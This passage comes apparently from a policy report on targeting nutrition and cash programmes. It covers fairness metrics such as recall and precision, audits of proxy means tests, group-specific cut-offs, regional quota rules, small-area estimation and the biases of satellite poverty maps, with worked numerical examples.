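Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, argue that recall is the natural measure when a programme gives out scarce help, because it is the chance that someone in need receives it. Precision is the share of the programme's places that go to people in need. For punishments, such as refusing bail, they would worry more about people whom the model wrongly flags. They prefer to compare groups by the ratio of their recalls. If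 a small programme reaches 10% of needy families in one group and 5% in another, the first group's chance of getting help is twice as good, but the exclusion errors of 90% and 95% look almost the same.

A group's AUROC depends only on the order of households within that group, so comparing AUROCs would not show who is selected. If a programme subtracted ten percentage points from the predicted probability of every household in B, fewer of B's families would qualify, but its AUROC would stay the same. Moving the 80 places also leaves both AUROCs unchanged.

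### Why equal calibration rarely brings equal recall

Suppose that the score is calibrated in both groups, so that a 40% probability of need means the same in A and in B. Recall can still differ, because the earlier formula for precision, rearranged for a single group, gives

recall = precision × selection rate ÷ share in need.

The share of needy households selected is 0.467 × 0.30 ÷ 0.20, or 70%, in A and 0.50 × 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 25%, in B. Precision is nearly equal and need is equally common, so the gap comes from the selection rate. The questionnaire separates needy households from the rest well in A and badly in B. The 700 households that the single cut-off rejects in A have an average probability of need of 9%, while the 900 that it rejects in B average 17%. Most of B's needy households are in that large rejected group, where scores are unremarkable.

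When precision is equal across groups, recall is equal only if the programme selects households from each group in proportion to the number in need. A single cut-off on a calibrated score does this only by coincidence, because groups usually differ in how common need is and in how well the questionnaire detects it.

To raise recall in B until it equals recall in A, a programme can either lower B's cut-off and raise A's, or keep one cut-off and add points to every score in B. Both methods give the same list, in which a family in B gets a place while a family in A with a higher probability of need does not. Separate cut-offs leave the probabilities accurate, whereas adding points makes the scores overstate need in B.

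When need differs between groups, a programme with equal recall and equal precision in each group can still give households that are not in need different chances of selection. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 rural households and 100 of 1,000 urban ones are in need, and that a programme reaches half of the needy households in each group with a precision of 50%. It selects 400 rural households, 200 of them not in need, and 100 urban households, 50 of them not in need. A household that is not in need therefore has a 33% chance of selection in the rural group (200 of 600) and a chance of under 6% in the urban group (50 of 900). Officials have to decide whether differences in recall, in precision or in this chance matter most, and when food is scarce it is hard to see why they would choose the last.

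### The price of narrowing a gap

In the table, moving 80 places from A to B narrows the recall gap from 45 points to 18. The 80 households that lose places in A include 30 in need, and the 80 that gain places in B include 24, so the programme reaches 184 needy households instead of 190. At the same rates, closing the rest of the gap would take about 53 more places. The programme would then reach about 90 needy households in each group, ten fewer in total than at the start. The real loss would be somewhat larger, because each further place would come from a needier household in A than the last and go to a less needy one in B.

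Rodolfa and colleagues measured this trade-off in four settings. Johnson County in Kansas wanted to choose 500 people with a history of mental health needs for outreach before they returned to jail. San José in California had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 pupils in the San Salvador area most likely to drop out, out of about 300,000 each year. The fourth setting used public data from DonorsChoose, an American website where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

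Before any adjustment, the models' recall differed widely between groups in every setting. In Kansas, it was 50% higher for white than for non-white people, and in El Salvador it differed by as much as 250% between pupils who were old for their grade and other pupils. To set the number of places for each group, the researchers ranked people within each group and went down the lists together, keeping the share of needy people reached equal across groups, until the places ran out. They then tested those allocations on people from a later period.

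The adjustment made recall much more equal. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings, and none of these changes was distinguishable from chance. In the invented example, precision over the whole list falls from 47.5% to 46%, a slightly larger change than in the four real cases.

Closing the gap may reduce accuracy more in nutrition programmes. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small partly because the lists were short. Near the top of a ranking, needy people are common just above and just below the cut-off, so moving a few places between groups loses little accuracy. The El Salvador list covered about 3% of pupils. A food programme that serves 20% or 40% of households has a much lower cut-off, where needy families are sparser and more places must move to close the same gap. The loss is also larger when the model predicts much worse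 for one group than for another, as it does for B.

### What audits of household programmes have found

Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) studied accuracy and fairness in household targeting by rebuilding the proxy means tests of Costa Rica and Colombia with machine learning, as the World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* describes. They pooled several years of surveys, with 22,000 records in Costa Rica and 462,000 in Colombia, and matched these to verified incomes in government files. They also computed new variables from the ages, sexes and schooling of household members.

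They then simulated programmes with as many places as there were poor people, 22% of the population in Costa Rica and 28% in Colombia, so inclusion and exclusion errors were equal. *How to Harness the Power of Data and Inference*, a chapter of the same book, reports that errors fell from around 30% to 24% in Costa Rica and from around 38% to 28% in Colombia. Pentland (2021), one of the researchers, gives a smaller relative cut for Colombia in the slides *tax data for social good*, 21% instead of 26%, and says that the change would bring in 920,000 poor people whom the old test excluded, on the same budget. Most of the gain came from the new variables, since a standard regression that used them achieved over half the improvement of the best machine-learning model.

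Noriega Campero's 2019 thesis, *Human and artificial intelligence in decision systems for social development*, found that both the existing rules and the new models created disparities across parts of the population, even though the new models had lower average error. For example, if a rule misses 28% of poor rural families and 48% of poor urban families, a new model that cuts both rates by ten points helps both groups but leaves the gap at 20 points. Noriega Campero responded with a tool that different social institutions could use to design fair targeting rules themselves, instead of leaving the choice to whoever builds the model.

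Costa Rica adopted the new model, but Colombia did not. Colombia has since begun to replace Sisbén, its household scoring system, with a social registry, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's case study *30 Years of Social Targeting in Colombia* (2025). Evidence from other countries is scarce. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* briefly reviews research on proxy means tests and cites only Noriega-Campero and colleagues on how fair the tests are compared with other methods.

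Georgia's government compared groups when it planned a new formula for its main cash benefit. The table shows some of the results, from a World Bank analysis reproduced in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*.

| Type of household | Share of all households | Share of those gaining eligibility | Share of those losing eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 50.8% | 76.6% | 71.7% |
| Headed by a woman | 26.1% | 28.8% | 37.8% |
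| No children | 43.8% | 21.6% | 78.5% |
| Three or more children | 8.5% | 27.6% | 4.5% |

The reform shifted eligibility towards large families and away from households without children, many of which presumably contain pensioners. Officials designed and tested compensation for pensioners, disabled people and internally displaced people, and its introduction in August 2015 reduced the number of losers. But the table counts winners and losers without regard to need. Some childless households may have lost a benefit they should never have had, and only a comparison of recall could separate those cases from mistaken exclusions.

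Formula errors are also only part of the reason that people go without support. AIR's *Equity and Cash Transfers in Brazil Colombia Mexico* (2026), a study by the American Institutes for Research, counts people as excluded if they meet a programme's criteria but do not receive the benefit, whatever the cause. The researchers used national surveys to measure coverage of eligible people, of people in poverty, and of each tenth of the income distribution, and they interviewed both recipients and people who received nothing. AIR's *Mejorando el acceso a transferencias monetarias en Brasil, Colombia y México* (2026) reports significant exclusion in Colombia and Mexico. An audit that simulates scores for surveyed households treats all of them as registered, so it understates exclusion in any group that registers less often.

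One such gap came to light in Peru when older people went to the bank and found that their pensions had stopped without warning. Journalists traced many of the stoppages to structural flaws in the country's household scoring system, which uses a proxy means test, and found no real improvement in those pensioners' living conditions, according to IJNet's *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program*. Comparing recall by age before the rules took effect would have been a simple way to look for such a problem.

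### When the record of need is skewed

Any bias in the survey's measure of need also biases an audit that relies on it. For example, auditing the American health software's cost predictions by race would have found little wrong.

Dietrich and colleagues list four reasons why a formula may predict more poverty in one group than in another. The group may really be poorer. The survey may record its consumption less accurately. Its circumstances may change more between the survey and the payments. Or the algorithm may rely on traits that predict poverty better in one group than in the other. An ordinary audit detects the fourth problem but mostly misses the second and third, because it checks the formula against the same survey that was used to set its weights.

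In their data from Malawi, poverty rose between the harvest and the lean season by about 11 percentage points among households of up to four people and by 7 points among larger ones. If interviewers collected all the data after the harvest, the formula and the audit would both miss the sharper fall in small households' living standards. A nutrition programme could guard against this by weighing and measuring children in a subsample during the lean season and repeating the comparison with those records.

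The choice of reference measure matters for areas as well as households. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tested maps built from phone and satellite data against an asset index. The maps had a recall of 0.83 against that index at a 25% cut-off, but the index itself identified only 17 of the 25 areas with the highest rates of consumption poverty. Results by province also showed weaknesses that a national average would have hidden.

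Recall is harder to measure when a programme ranks households by expected gain, as Kallus and Zhou (2019) point out in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*. It is then the share of families who would benefit from a ration that get one. Researchers can observe how a family fares with the ration or without it, but never both, so nobody knows for certain which families would have benefited. Even a randomised trial does not solve this, and auditors can at best work out a range that contains the true gap in recall between groups. This is a practical argument for ranking by need, at least for officials who expect to have to defend the list.

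### Small, overlapping and missing groups

Recall is calculated only from households in need, and there are often few of them. Suppose the auditors in the two-group example had interviewed 100 households in each group and found 20 in need in each. With the same recalls of 70% and 25%, the margin of error on the 45-point gap would be about 28 points, or more if the interviewers had sampled neighbours. With data on all 200 households in need in each group, the margin would be about 9 points. Auditors can pool survey rounds or interview extra households from a small group. They should also publish the margin with the figure, though a wide margin does not mean that a group has no problem.

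Corrections are also unreliable for small groups. In Kansas, Hispanic people made up about 11% of the people the county could choose from. Rodolfa and colleagues tried picking the best model separately for each ethnic group, but this closed the gap for Hispanic people less well than using one model with separate cut-offs. They think this happened because a model can look unusually good on a small group by luck. The programme then underestimates how many places it needs to reach the group's needy members, assigns too few and misses more of them than planned. When the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20%, the separate models did about as well as the single model.

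Checking one trait at a time can miss gaps between groups defined by several traits. Suppose that 50 households are in need in each of four groups, and that recall is 70% for rural households headed by men and urban households headed by women, but 30% for the other two groups. Recall is then 50% for rural and urban households overall, and for households headed by men and by women overall. An audit of region and sex separately would show no gap, even though needy rural households headed by women were less than half as likely to be selected as those headed by men. Checking every combination is rarely possible. Eight regions, two kinds of location, two sexes of head and three household sizes make 96 combinations, so a survey with 1,000 needy households would have about ten in each. Officials do better to check a few combinations that local organisations have reason to worry about. Adjusting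 for one trait can also widen a gap in another, a problem that Rodolfa and colleagues leave for later work.

Some groups are missing from the data altogether. A survey that draws its sample from a list of settled households tends to miss nomads, people in camps and people who sleep in the street, so their recall cannot be calculated. In Togo, the phone-based method did not unfairly disadvantage women or any ethnic, religious or age group, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary from a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. But it would miss the roughly 15% of households with no mobile phone. A method can therefore perform well in comparisons of the usual groups and still exclude another group entirely.

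Other surveys reach people but don't record which group they belong to. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit by the algorithm auditor Eticas of a system that scored millions of children for risk. Children were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk score if a relative had been through the child protection agency, and the auditors concluded that the model in practice detected poverty. They recommended that officials measure how well it worked for each subgroup and record indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation, not as an input to the score. The findings came out six years later because nobody was obliged to publish them.

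Outsiders often cannot run their own audit. Dietrich and colleagues found ten public cash programmes in East Africa that use proxy means tests. Half shared information on their targeting method, and only one had published its full weights.

### Whether to use different cut-offs

The main objection to separate cut-offs comes from people in group A. Thirty of their needy families would lose places so that 24 needy families in B could gain them, and the families turned away in A had, on average, a 37.5% probability of need, against 30% for those who replaced them. Economists call the principle at stake horizontal equity, meaning that a programme should treat similar households alike. *Designing equitable algorithms* argues more generally that fairness constraints can conflict with people's welfare. If the purpose of a ration is to reach as many hungry families as possible, reaching six fewer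 is a real loss, even if it is a small percentage.

The reply is that a score reflects only what the questionnaire records, and the questionnaire collects better information about A. A mother in B whose child is underweight may have no way to show it in her answers about roofs and appliances. With a single cut-off for both groups, her chance of help is about a third of that of an equally needy mother in A. Programmes already make exceptions to horizontal equity. Mexico's Oportunidades let families stay on at scores that would have kept new applicants out, so that they didn't lose the money as soon as their living conditions improved. Its predecessor, PROGRESA, ranked indigenous households higher than others, according to *What Do Policies Value?* (2023), from Columbia University's Center for Development Economics and Policy.

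*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes limiting the damage by considering only rules that cannot be improved for one group without harming another, and then choosing the fairest of those. In the example, taking the 180 highest-scoring households in B meets the first condition if no better ranking is available. Allocating B's 180 places by lottery would not, because it would reach about 36 needy households instead of 74.

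A better questionnaire for B would weaken the objection. In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020) found that gathering more information about people lenders know little about, such as those with no credit score, can substantially improve the allocation of limited resources. A food programme could send staff to visit families in B just below the cut-off. If the visits raised the number of needy households among the 80 extra places from 24 to more than 30, moving the places would reach more needy families in total and also narrow the gap. Visits cost money that could buy food, so they make most sense for a group with a large gap.

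Whether separate cut-offs are lawful depends on the country and the trait. In the United States, courts apply their strictest review to official decisions based on race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at two universities, so a cut-off that differed by race would be very hard to defend. India's constitution expressly allows the state to make special provision for women, children and disadvantaged castes and tribes. Household size and age usually raise fewer legal difficulties than ethnicity or religion. Officials who avoid separate cut-offs on legal grounds should also check the formula, because some formulas already use the sex of the household head or the family's religion as predictors, and so treat otherwise identical households differently.

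Separate cut-offs are also harder to explain to the people they affect. Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues, who worked with the lead researcher of the Costa Rican and Colombian study, built a display that shows social workers and applicants the facts behind a household's score (*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, 2021). With separate cut-offs, staff would also have to explain to a rejected applicant why a neighbour with the same score got a place. This is easiest when the groups are regions, since many programmes already have regional quotas.

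## Dividing places between regions

A programme can choose households from one national ranking, or it can give each region a quota for local offices to fill. Either way, some regions get more places per undernourished child than others. The choice among common rules for dividing the budget can move tens of thousands of places between regions.

### One budget, five rules

Suppose that a country has three regions and a supplement programme with 80,000 places, enough for one young child in five.

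| Region | Children | Share stunted | Stunted children | Children in the poorest fifth by wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100,000 | 40% | 40,000 | 45,000 |
| South | 200,000 | 25% | 50,000 | 32,000 |
| City | 100,000 | 15% | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 26% | 105,000 | 80,000 |

The North has the highest stunting rate, but the South has the most stunted children. Officials could divide the places in at least five ways.

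| Rule | North | South | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national cut-off on the wealth index | 45,000 | 32,000 | 3,000 |
| Quotas by population | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Quotas by predicted poverty, from an imperfect map | 32,500 | 36,000 | 11,500 |
| Quotas by stunting rate | 40,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Quotas by number of stunted children | 30,500 | 38,100 | 11,400 |

With one national cut-off, nobody decides how many places each region gets. The City has 14.3% of the stunted children but receives 3.75% of the places, because city families tend to have electricity and concrete floors, which raise a wealth score. Even if every City place went to a stunted child, 12,000 of the City's 15,000 stunted children would not get one. The North has 5,000 more places than stunted children.

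Quotas by population need only a census and are easy to defend in parliament. However, they give the City 5,000 more places than it has stunted children, and the North only half as many places as it has stunted children.

Quotas by predicted poverty are proportional to the estimated number of poor people in each region. If the map were exact and the poverty line sat at the poorest fifth, this rule would give the same split as the national cut-off. But maps, like household formulas, pull their predictions towards the average. The row in the table assumes that the map moves each region's poverty rate halfway to the national 20%, lowering the North's rate from 45% to 32.5% and raising the City's from 3% to 11.5%. This error happens to bring the City's quota close to its share of stunted children. A more accurate poverty map would take those extra places away from the City, because poverty and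 stunting are distributed differently across this country's regions.

Quotas based on stunting rates divide the places in the ratio 40 to 25 to 15, ignoring the size of each region. The South gets one place for every two stunted children, while the North and the City get one for every stunted child. To account for size, officials multiply each region's rate by its number of children, which bases the quotas on the number of stunted children. Every region then gets about 76 places for every 100 stunted children.

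### How well staff can find children within a region

A quota sets how many children a region can serve, but the number of stunted children who benefit also depends on how well local staff can identify them. The best split between regions changes with that ability. For the given quotas, the next table compares a lottery within each region with perfect identification. The last row adds a rule that fills places in the region with the highest rate before any other.

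| Rule | Stunted children reached by a lottery within regions | Stunted children reached if staff could identify every one |
|---|---|---|
| The national cut-off's split | 26,450 | 75,000 |
| Population | 21,000 | 75,000 |
| Stunting rate | 24,500 | 80,000 |
| Number of stunted children | 23,400 | 80,000 |
| Everything to the North | 32,000 | 40,000 |

With a lottery, a place reaches a stunted child 40% of the time in the North and 15% of the time in the City, so moving any place from the City to the North raises the expected number of stunted children reached. With perfect identification, each place in a region reaches a stunted child until all the stunted children there have one, and giving every place to the North wastes half the budget. Real household scores perform much more like the lottery than like perfect identification, as the African surveys showed.

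Fairness between regions also depends on how well staff can identify stunted children. If they could identify every one, quotas based on the number of stunted children would give each of them a 76% chance of a place in every region. Under a lottery, the same quotas would give a stunted child a 30% chance in the North, 19% in the South and 11% in the City, and the chances would be equal only if quotas were based on population. A programme that weighs and measures children can therefore justify quotas based on the number stunted more easily than one that relies on a wealth score.

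Local offices also need a score that distinguishes between families within their own region, which the asset index failed to do in Togo's poorest cantons. Officials could give extra places to regions where the score works badly, but the Bangladeshi results by division show that it takes many cases to tell whether a score performs badly in a region or only appears to by chance. Regional quotas also create a different cut-off in each region, which raises the same objections as other group-specific cut-offs.

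### Estimating need in small areas

Every rule except population depends on estimates. Suppose a survey measured 300 children in the City and found 15% of them stunted. The margin of error is at least four percentage points, so the City could have between 11,000 and 19,000 stunted children, and its quota under the last rule could be between about 8,700 and 13,900 places. Many countries run programmes by district, but a national survey may have visited only a few villages in each district, or none.

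Small-area estimation makes up for thin samples by combining each district's own survey figure with information from other districts. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × district's own figure + (1 − w) × neighbours' average,

where w is the variance of true rates between districts, divided by the sum of that variance and the district's sampling variance. Suppose that true rates typically differ between districts by 10 points. A district's survey figure is 60%, its neighbours average 35%, and so few households answered that the figure has a standard error of 15 points. Then w is 100 ÷ (100 + 225), or 0.31, and the estimate is 43%. With a standard error of 5 points, w would be 0.8 and the estimate 55%.

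*Mapping Subnational Vulnerability to Inadequate Micronutrient Intake* (Ishida, Osman and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to iron, folate and vitamin B12. The researchers, from Oxford, WFP and elsewhere, used surveys of the food households consumed in a week. They converted the food into nutrients and counted a household's intake as inadequate if it fell short of its members' requirements. For iron, where requirements vary more, they counted a household's intake as inadequate if the probability of inadequacy was above 50%. The method assumes that families share food according to energy needs, so it cannot show which member goes short. It also measures diet rather than deficiency, which would take a blood test.

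Rwanda's 2023–24 survey covered 15,054 households, enough to give reliable figures for all 30 districts. The researchers drew 500 smaller samples from it, each about as sparse as a typical national survey, and tested how closely their models' estimates matched the full survey's district figures. In the sparser of two sample designs, the best model reduced the average error from 7.4 to 5.4 percentage points for vitamin B12 and from 5.7 to 4.0 points for iron, compared with using the sample figures alone.

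The error ranges improved even more. A 90% range should contain the true figure nine times in ten, but the ranges from the thin samples contained it only 74% of the time for vitamin B12 and 72% for iron. The best model's ranges contained it 92% of the time for both. A ministry relying on the thin samples would have been wrong about its districts more often than the ranges implied. Results in real use would probably be somewhat worse, because the test samples came from the same survey as the reference figures.

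Outside Rwanda, the researchers judged each estimate by its coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate). By a common convention, an estimate with a coefficient above 33.3% is too unreliable to publish, and one between 16.6% and 33.3% should be interpreted with caution.

| Areas with a coefficient of variation above the limit | Survey alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
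| Senegal, vitamin B12, above 16.6% | 35 | 32 |
| Senegal, vitamin B12, above 33.3% | 14 | 5 |
| Nigeria, iron, above 16.6% | 206 | 265 |
| Nigeria, iron, above 33.3% | 55 | 3 |
| Nigeria, vitamin B12, above 16.6% | 205 | 313 |
| Nigeria, vitamin B12, above 33.3% | 68 | 6 |

Senegal has 46 departments, and all its modelled estimates for iron and folate fell within the stricter limit. Nigeria has 774 local areas, and its survey visited 741 of them, many only a few times. The model removed nearly all of Nigeria's worst estimates but increased the number that needed caution. Some of that increase may reflect more realistic error estimates, since the Rwandan test showed that error is underestimated when samples are small.

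Ishida and colleagues warn that the Nigerian model can hide true local extremes by pulling them towards the average. This error always reduces the quotas of the districts in most need. In the invented district above, if the true rate were 60%, an estimate of 43% would cut its quota by more than a quarter. Officials could reserve some places for districts that local health workers report as unusually bad, and send a survey team to check.

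Better estimates for each region do not necessarily produce a better ranking of regions. In *Context-Conditioned Generative Models Enable Subnational Refinement of Sparse Humanitarian Surveys*, Sibilla, Voukelatou and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on small samples from eight household surveys in six countries. The model uses facts about a place, such as travel time to market and estimated wealth, to produce artificial household records where there are few real ones. These records reproduced the spread of local outcomes better than reusing the sampled households did.

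The effect on rankings was mixed. The rank correlation with the full survey rose by 0.05 to 0.25 in three surveys, from Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Yemen. There was no clear difference in four others, from Ethiopia, Mozambique and Sri Lanka. In a second Nigerian survey the ranking got worse, mainly for micronutrients. Sibilla and colleagues explain that when the error in each region's estimate is about as large as the differences between regions, reducing the error may still not put the regions in the right order.

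Errors in ranking regions matter most for programmes that serve only the worst few. If two districts on either side of the cutoff have true rates of 31% and 30%, the first would lose its whole allocation if they were swapped in the ranking, whereas proportional quotas would barely change.

### Maps from satellites

When surveys cover too few households or are too old even for small-area methods, governments turn to satellite images, as Togo's did when it chose its poorest cantons. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) tested how such maps perform in towns and in the countryside in ten countries. For each country, they matched survey measures of living standards to numerical summaries of satellite images. They trained a regression on 75% of the areas, used it to predict living standards in the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

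The maps ranked areas well across whole countries, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.83. In every country, the correlation was substantially lower within urban areas, within rural areas, or within both. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. A simulated programme for the poorest 20% of areas identified 54% to 71% of them when it covered the whole country, 46% to 65% when it covered only urban areas, and 38% to 73% when it covered only rural areas.

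Much of the maps' national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing towns from villages. Towns are richer on average in all ten countries, and they are easy to recognise from above. The maps also tended to be more accurate in countries where wealth and urban location were more closely correlated. A map will therefore probably be less accurate than its published figure when a ministry uses it to choose among rural districts.

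The errors also shifted aid between urban and rural areas. Compared with allocation based on the surveys, allocation based on the maps gave rural areas 1 to 5 percentage points less in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Peru, and 2 to 3 points more in the Philippines and the United States.

Shrinkage towards the mean explains most of the rural losses. It raises the predicted wealth of the poorest areas, which are mostly rural in these countries, so some of them end up above the cut-off and lose their places to poor urban areas.

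The opposite error occurs when a model has learned to associate dense buildings and paved roads with wealth, and so overestimates the wealth of crowded slums. Where many poor people live in towns, this error shifts places from them to the countryside. Urban location was weakly linked to wealth in the United States and fairly weakly linked in the Philippines, so this error outweighed the shrinkage in both countries.

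Aiken and colleagues checked these explanations by adding random noise to the true wealth figures until they were as inaccurate as the maps. The noisy figures made rural areas look too rich in most countries, usually by more than the maps did. In the Philippines and the United States, the maps made rural areas look too poor, which random noise would not do. Nigeria's map ranked rural areas slightly too poor on average, but allocating aid by it still gave them too little, presumably because the errors among the very poorest areas differed from those in other areas.

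The researchers tried two corrections. The first adds one fixed amount to all urban predictions and a different one to all rural predictions, so that each group's average matches the survey. This corrects only the shrinkage, and it raised the rural share everywhere. It therefore risked making the allocation worse in the Philippines and the United States, and in Mexico it created a bias towards rural areas that the original map did not have. The second correction reserves separate shares of places for urban and rural areas, based on where the poorest areas were in the survey data. With official urban and rural labels, this brought the allocation close to the correct one in all ten countries.

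Neither correction helped much when the researchers replaced the official labels with labels predicted from the satellite images. The wealth model already uses the image features that make a place look urban, so a label from the same image adds almost no new information. A poor, built-up settlement and a rich one would get the same label and the same adjustment. A ministry therefore needs a true label for every area it plans to serve, not only those in the survey. Many governments keep such a classification for their census, although it may be out of date where towns are growing fast.

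### What newer maps have changed

Newer maps need less survey data and can track changes over time. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempov, a model first trained on three million pairs of images, each showing the same settlement in different seasons, so that it would learn to ignore crops and weather. It was then adjusted using survey data on wealth. In Malawi, Tempov used 144 surveyed locations, a tenth of the sample, and was about as accurate as rival models that used the full sample.

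Old data can be a poor basis for quotas. Zheng and colleagues found that Malawi's 2008 census explained only 42% of the variation in wealth between places in 2018. Mozambique's 2007 census predicted the 2017 figures less accurately than assigning every place the 2017 average. Part of that error may come from a general change in living standards, which would not alter the ranking of places.

Trained on full censuses from both years, Tempov explained 69% of the variation in how much places had changed in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique. With only 5% of the earlier census, both figures fell to about 30%, and few countries that need a map have two recent censuses. The study also mapped Africa for 2015 and 2025 in squares six kilometres wide, with an R² of 0.63 against surveys from 34 countries. These maps still need to be checked for bias between town and countryside, because a high R² for a continent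 can come largely from telling cities from villages.

Other researchers have started to publish the uncertainty of each estimate. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model on about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries to score wealth from 0 to 100. Its R² of 0.75 was near the top of those reported in eight recent papers. The range that should contain a neighbourhood's true score nine times in ten was typically 28.7 points wide. Around the average score, this range ran from about 18 to 47, which spans homes with basic floors and few durable goods as well as homes with televisions and refrigerators. With a poverty line at 20, the model misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13% of those above it.

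Pettersson and colleagues propose surveying only the neighbourhoods where the model's prediction is too uncertain to settle eligibility. They first compare the model's predicted ranges with a small set of surveyed neighbourhoods that were not used to train it, and adjust the ranges until the error rates stay under a chosen limit. Neighbourhoods whose whole range lies above the eligibility line get nothing, those whose whole range lies below it get aid without a further survey, and survey teams visit the rest. In simulations, this method delivered substantially more aid per eligible recipient than the alternatives while capping the share of eligible neighbourhoods left out. The cap holds only on average, and only if the surveyed neighbourhoods resemble those the programme will serve. It does not prevent mistakes from being concentrated in slums, so officials should check urban and rural errors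 separately.

Combining data sources also helps. In Sri Lanka, a map based on phone and satellite data found 86% of the 25 poorest of 331 divisions by assets, compared with 69% using satellite data alone and 67% using phone data alone, according to *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*. Errors were 10.8% larger in small areas that differed sharply from their neighbours, so a map that smooths over such differences could miss a poor settlement inside a prosperous district. Rankings by assets and by consumption poverty differed by an average of 13 percentile points among the poorest and richest divisions, but by 28 in the middle third. An asset index is therefore more reliable for finding the poorest divisions than for dividing places among those in the middle. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, treats the new maps as a complement to conventional poverty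 statistics, which fits these results.

### When one variable takes over an index

An area index can also go wrong through simple arithmetic. The Area Deprivation Index ranks American neighbourhoods on 17 measures of education, work, income and housing, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, has used it to adjust payments. *Balanced Area Deprivation Index (bADI)* (Morid, Tillman and Halperin, 2025) describes a scheme for groups of doctors and hospitals in which Medicare raised the spending benchmark by $30 for patients in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods and lowered it by $6 for those in the least deprived half.

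The index multiplies each variable by a weight without first putting the variables on a common scale. Some are percentages and others are dollar amounts, so those with the largest numbers dominate the score. For example, an invented index might give a weight of 0.5 each to the percentage of adults without a high-school diploma and the median home value, with higher home values lowering the score.

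| | Without a diploma | Home value | Score from raw figures | Score from standardised figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood A | 40% | $600,000 | −299,980 | 1.125 |
| Neighbourhood B | 10% | $300,000 | −149,995 | 0 |

In the raw score, education contributes at most 20 points and home value up to 300,000, so B ranks as far more deprived than A. The last column shows the score with both items standardised. It is based on the assumption that the average neighbourhood has 12% of adults without a diploma, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and homes worth $350,000, with a standard deviation of $200,000. A's education figure is 3.5 standard deviations above average and its home value is 1.25 above, so A now ranks as more deprived than B. Analysts standardise every item in a household wealth index for the same reason.

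In New York City, the correlation between the real index and median home value was 0.98. The South Bronx is in one of the poorest congressional districts in the country, and its life expectancy is in the bottom two fifths nationally. But the index ranked it among the less deprived areas, along with a wealthy district whose life expectancy is among the highest. Allocating money by the index therefore shifts it from poor people in areas with expensive land to poor people in areas with cheap land.

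Morid and colleagues rebuilt the index from the same 17 facts after standardising them. In the typical county, its correlation with home values fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The new version was also more strongly related to life expectancy and to 33 of 36 health measures. This is better evidence of improvement than the weaker link to home values, because housing costs are part of deprivation. The researchers work for Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, which has an interest in how Medicare pays, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. A nutrition programme can run the same check in minutes by removing one variable at a time and seeing whether the ranking of regions changes sharply.

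### Choosing areas instead of individuals

If area estimates are good enough, a programme might skip household scores and serve nearly everyone in the worst-off areas. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024), in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, worked out when this is the better choice. In their model, people live in areas of equal size, and each person has a level of welfare between 0 and 1. Helping one person costs c and raises that person's welfare by δ, up to the maximum of 1, so people above 1 − δ gain less. A planner with a budget B wants the largest total gain.

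Under individual-level allocation, the planner pays a price p for predictions of everyone's welfare and then helps the people with the lowest predictions. Even if the predictions are perfect, the remaining money buys a gain of at most

(B − p) × δ / c.

Under area-level allocation, the planner ranks areas by the share of their people who are well off and starts where that share is lowest, paying nothing for predictions. Local staff then help everyone in the area except the best-off fraction q, whom they are assumed to recognise most of the time.

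Let r be the average share of people who are well off, and let G be the Gini index of those shares, which is 0 when all areas are alike and rises as they differ. For a small budget, area-level allocation gains at least

(B × δ / c) × (1 − r + r × G),

even if local staff leave nobody out. The 1 − r is what a lottery would achieve, and r × G is the benefit of knowing which areas are worse off. Comparing the two formulas, the area method is certain to win if p/B is greater than r × (1 − G). With r at 0.5 and G at 0.25, predictions would have to use up more than 37.5% of the budget.

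The area method does much better if local staff can leave out the well-off. If 30% of the people in the chosen areas are well off and staff skip exactly those people, everyone who gets help gains the full δ. No method can do better, so any money spent on predictions is wasted. This outcome is more likely when inequality between areas is high, because some areas then have very few well-off people, and when the budget is low, because the planner then serves only the worst-off areas.

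Shirali and colleagues write that prediction wins "only when between-unit inequality is low and the intervention budget is high", so either high inequality or a low budget is enough to favour targeting by area. In the proofs, however, one method "dominates" another only if it does at least as well for every possible set of areas with the stated features. Prediction may therefore still be better in a particular country even where it does not dominate.

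The researchers illustrated this with American school districts, using household income as the measure of welfare. They assumed that predictions cost 20% of the budget, that the budget covered half the districts, and that staff could avoid the best-off 30% of pupils. Choosing districts beat choosing pupils in eight districts around Los Angeles and in New York, but choosing pupils won in Utah, where districts are more alike. The 20% assumption is high compared with Cox's Bazar, where screening with the proxy means test took only about 2.5% of the budget.

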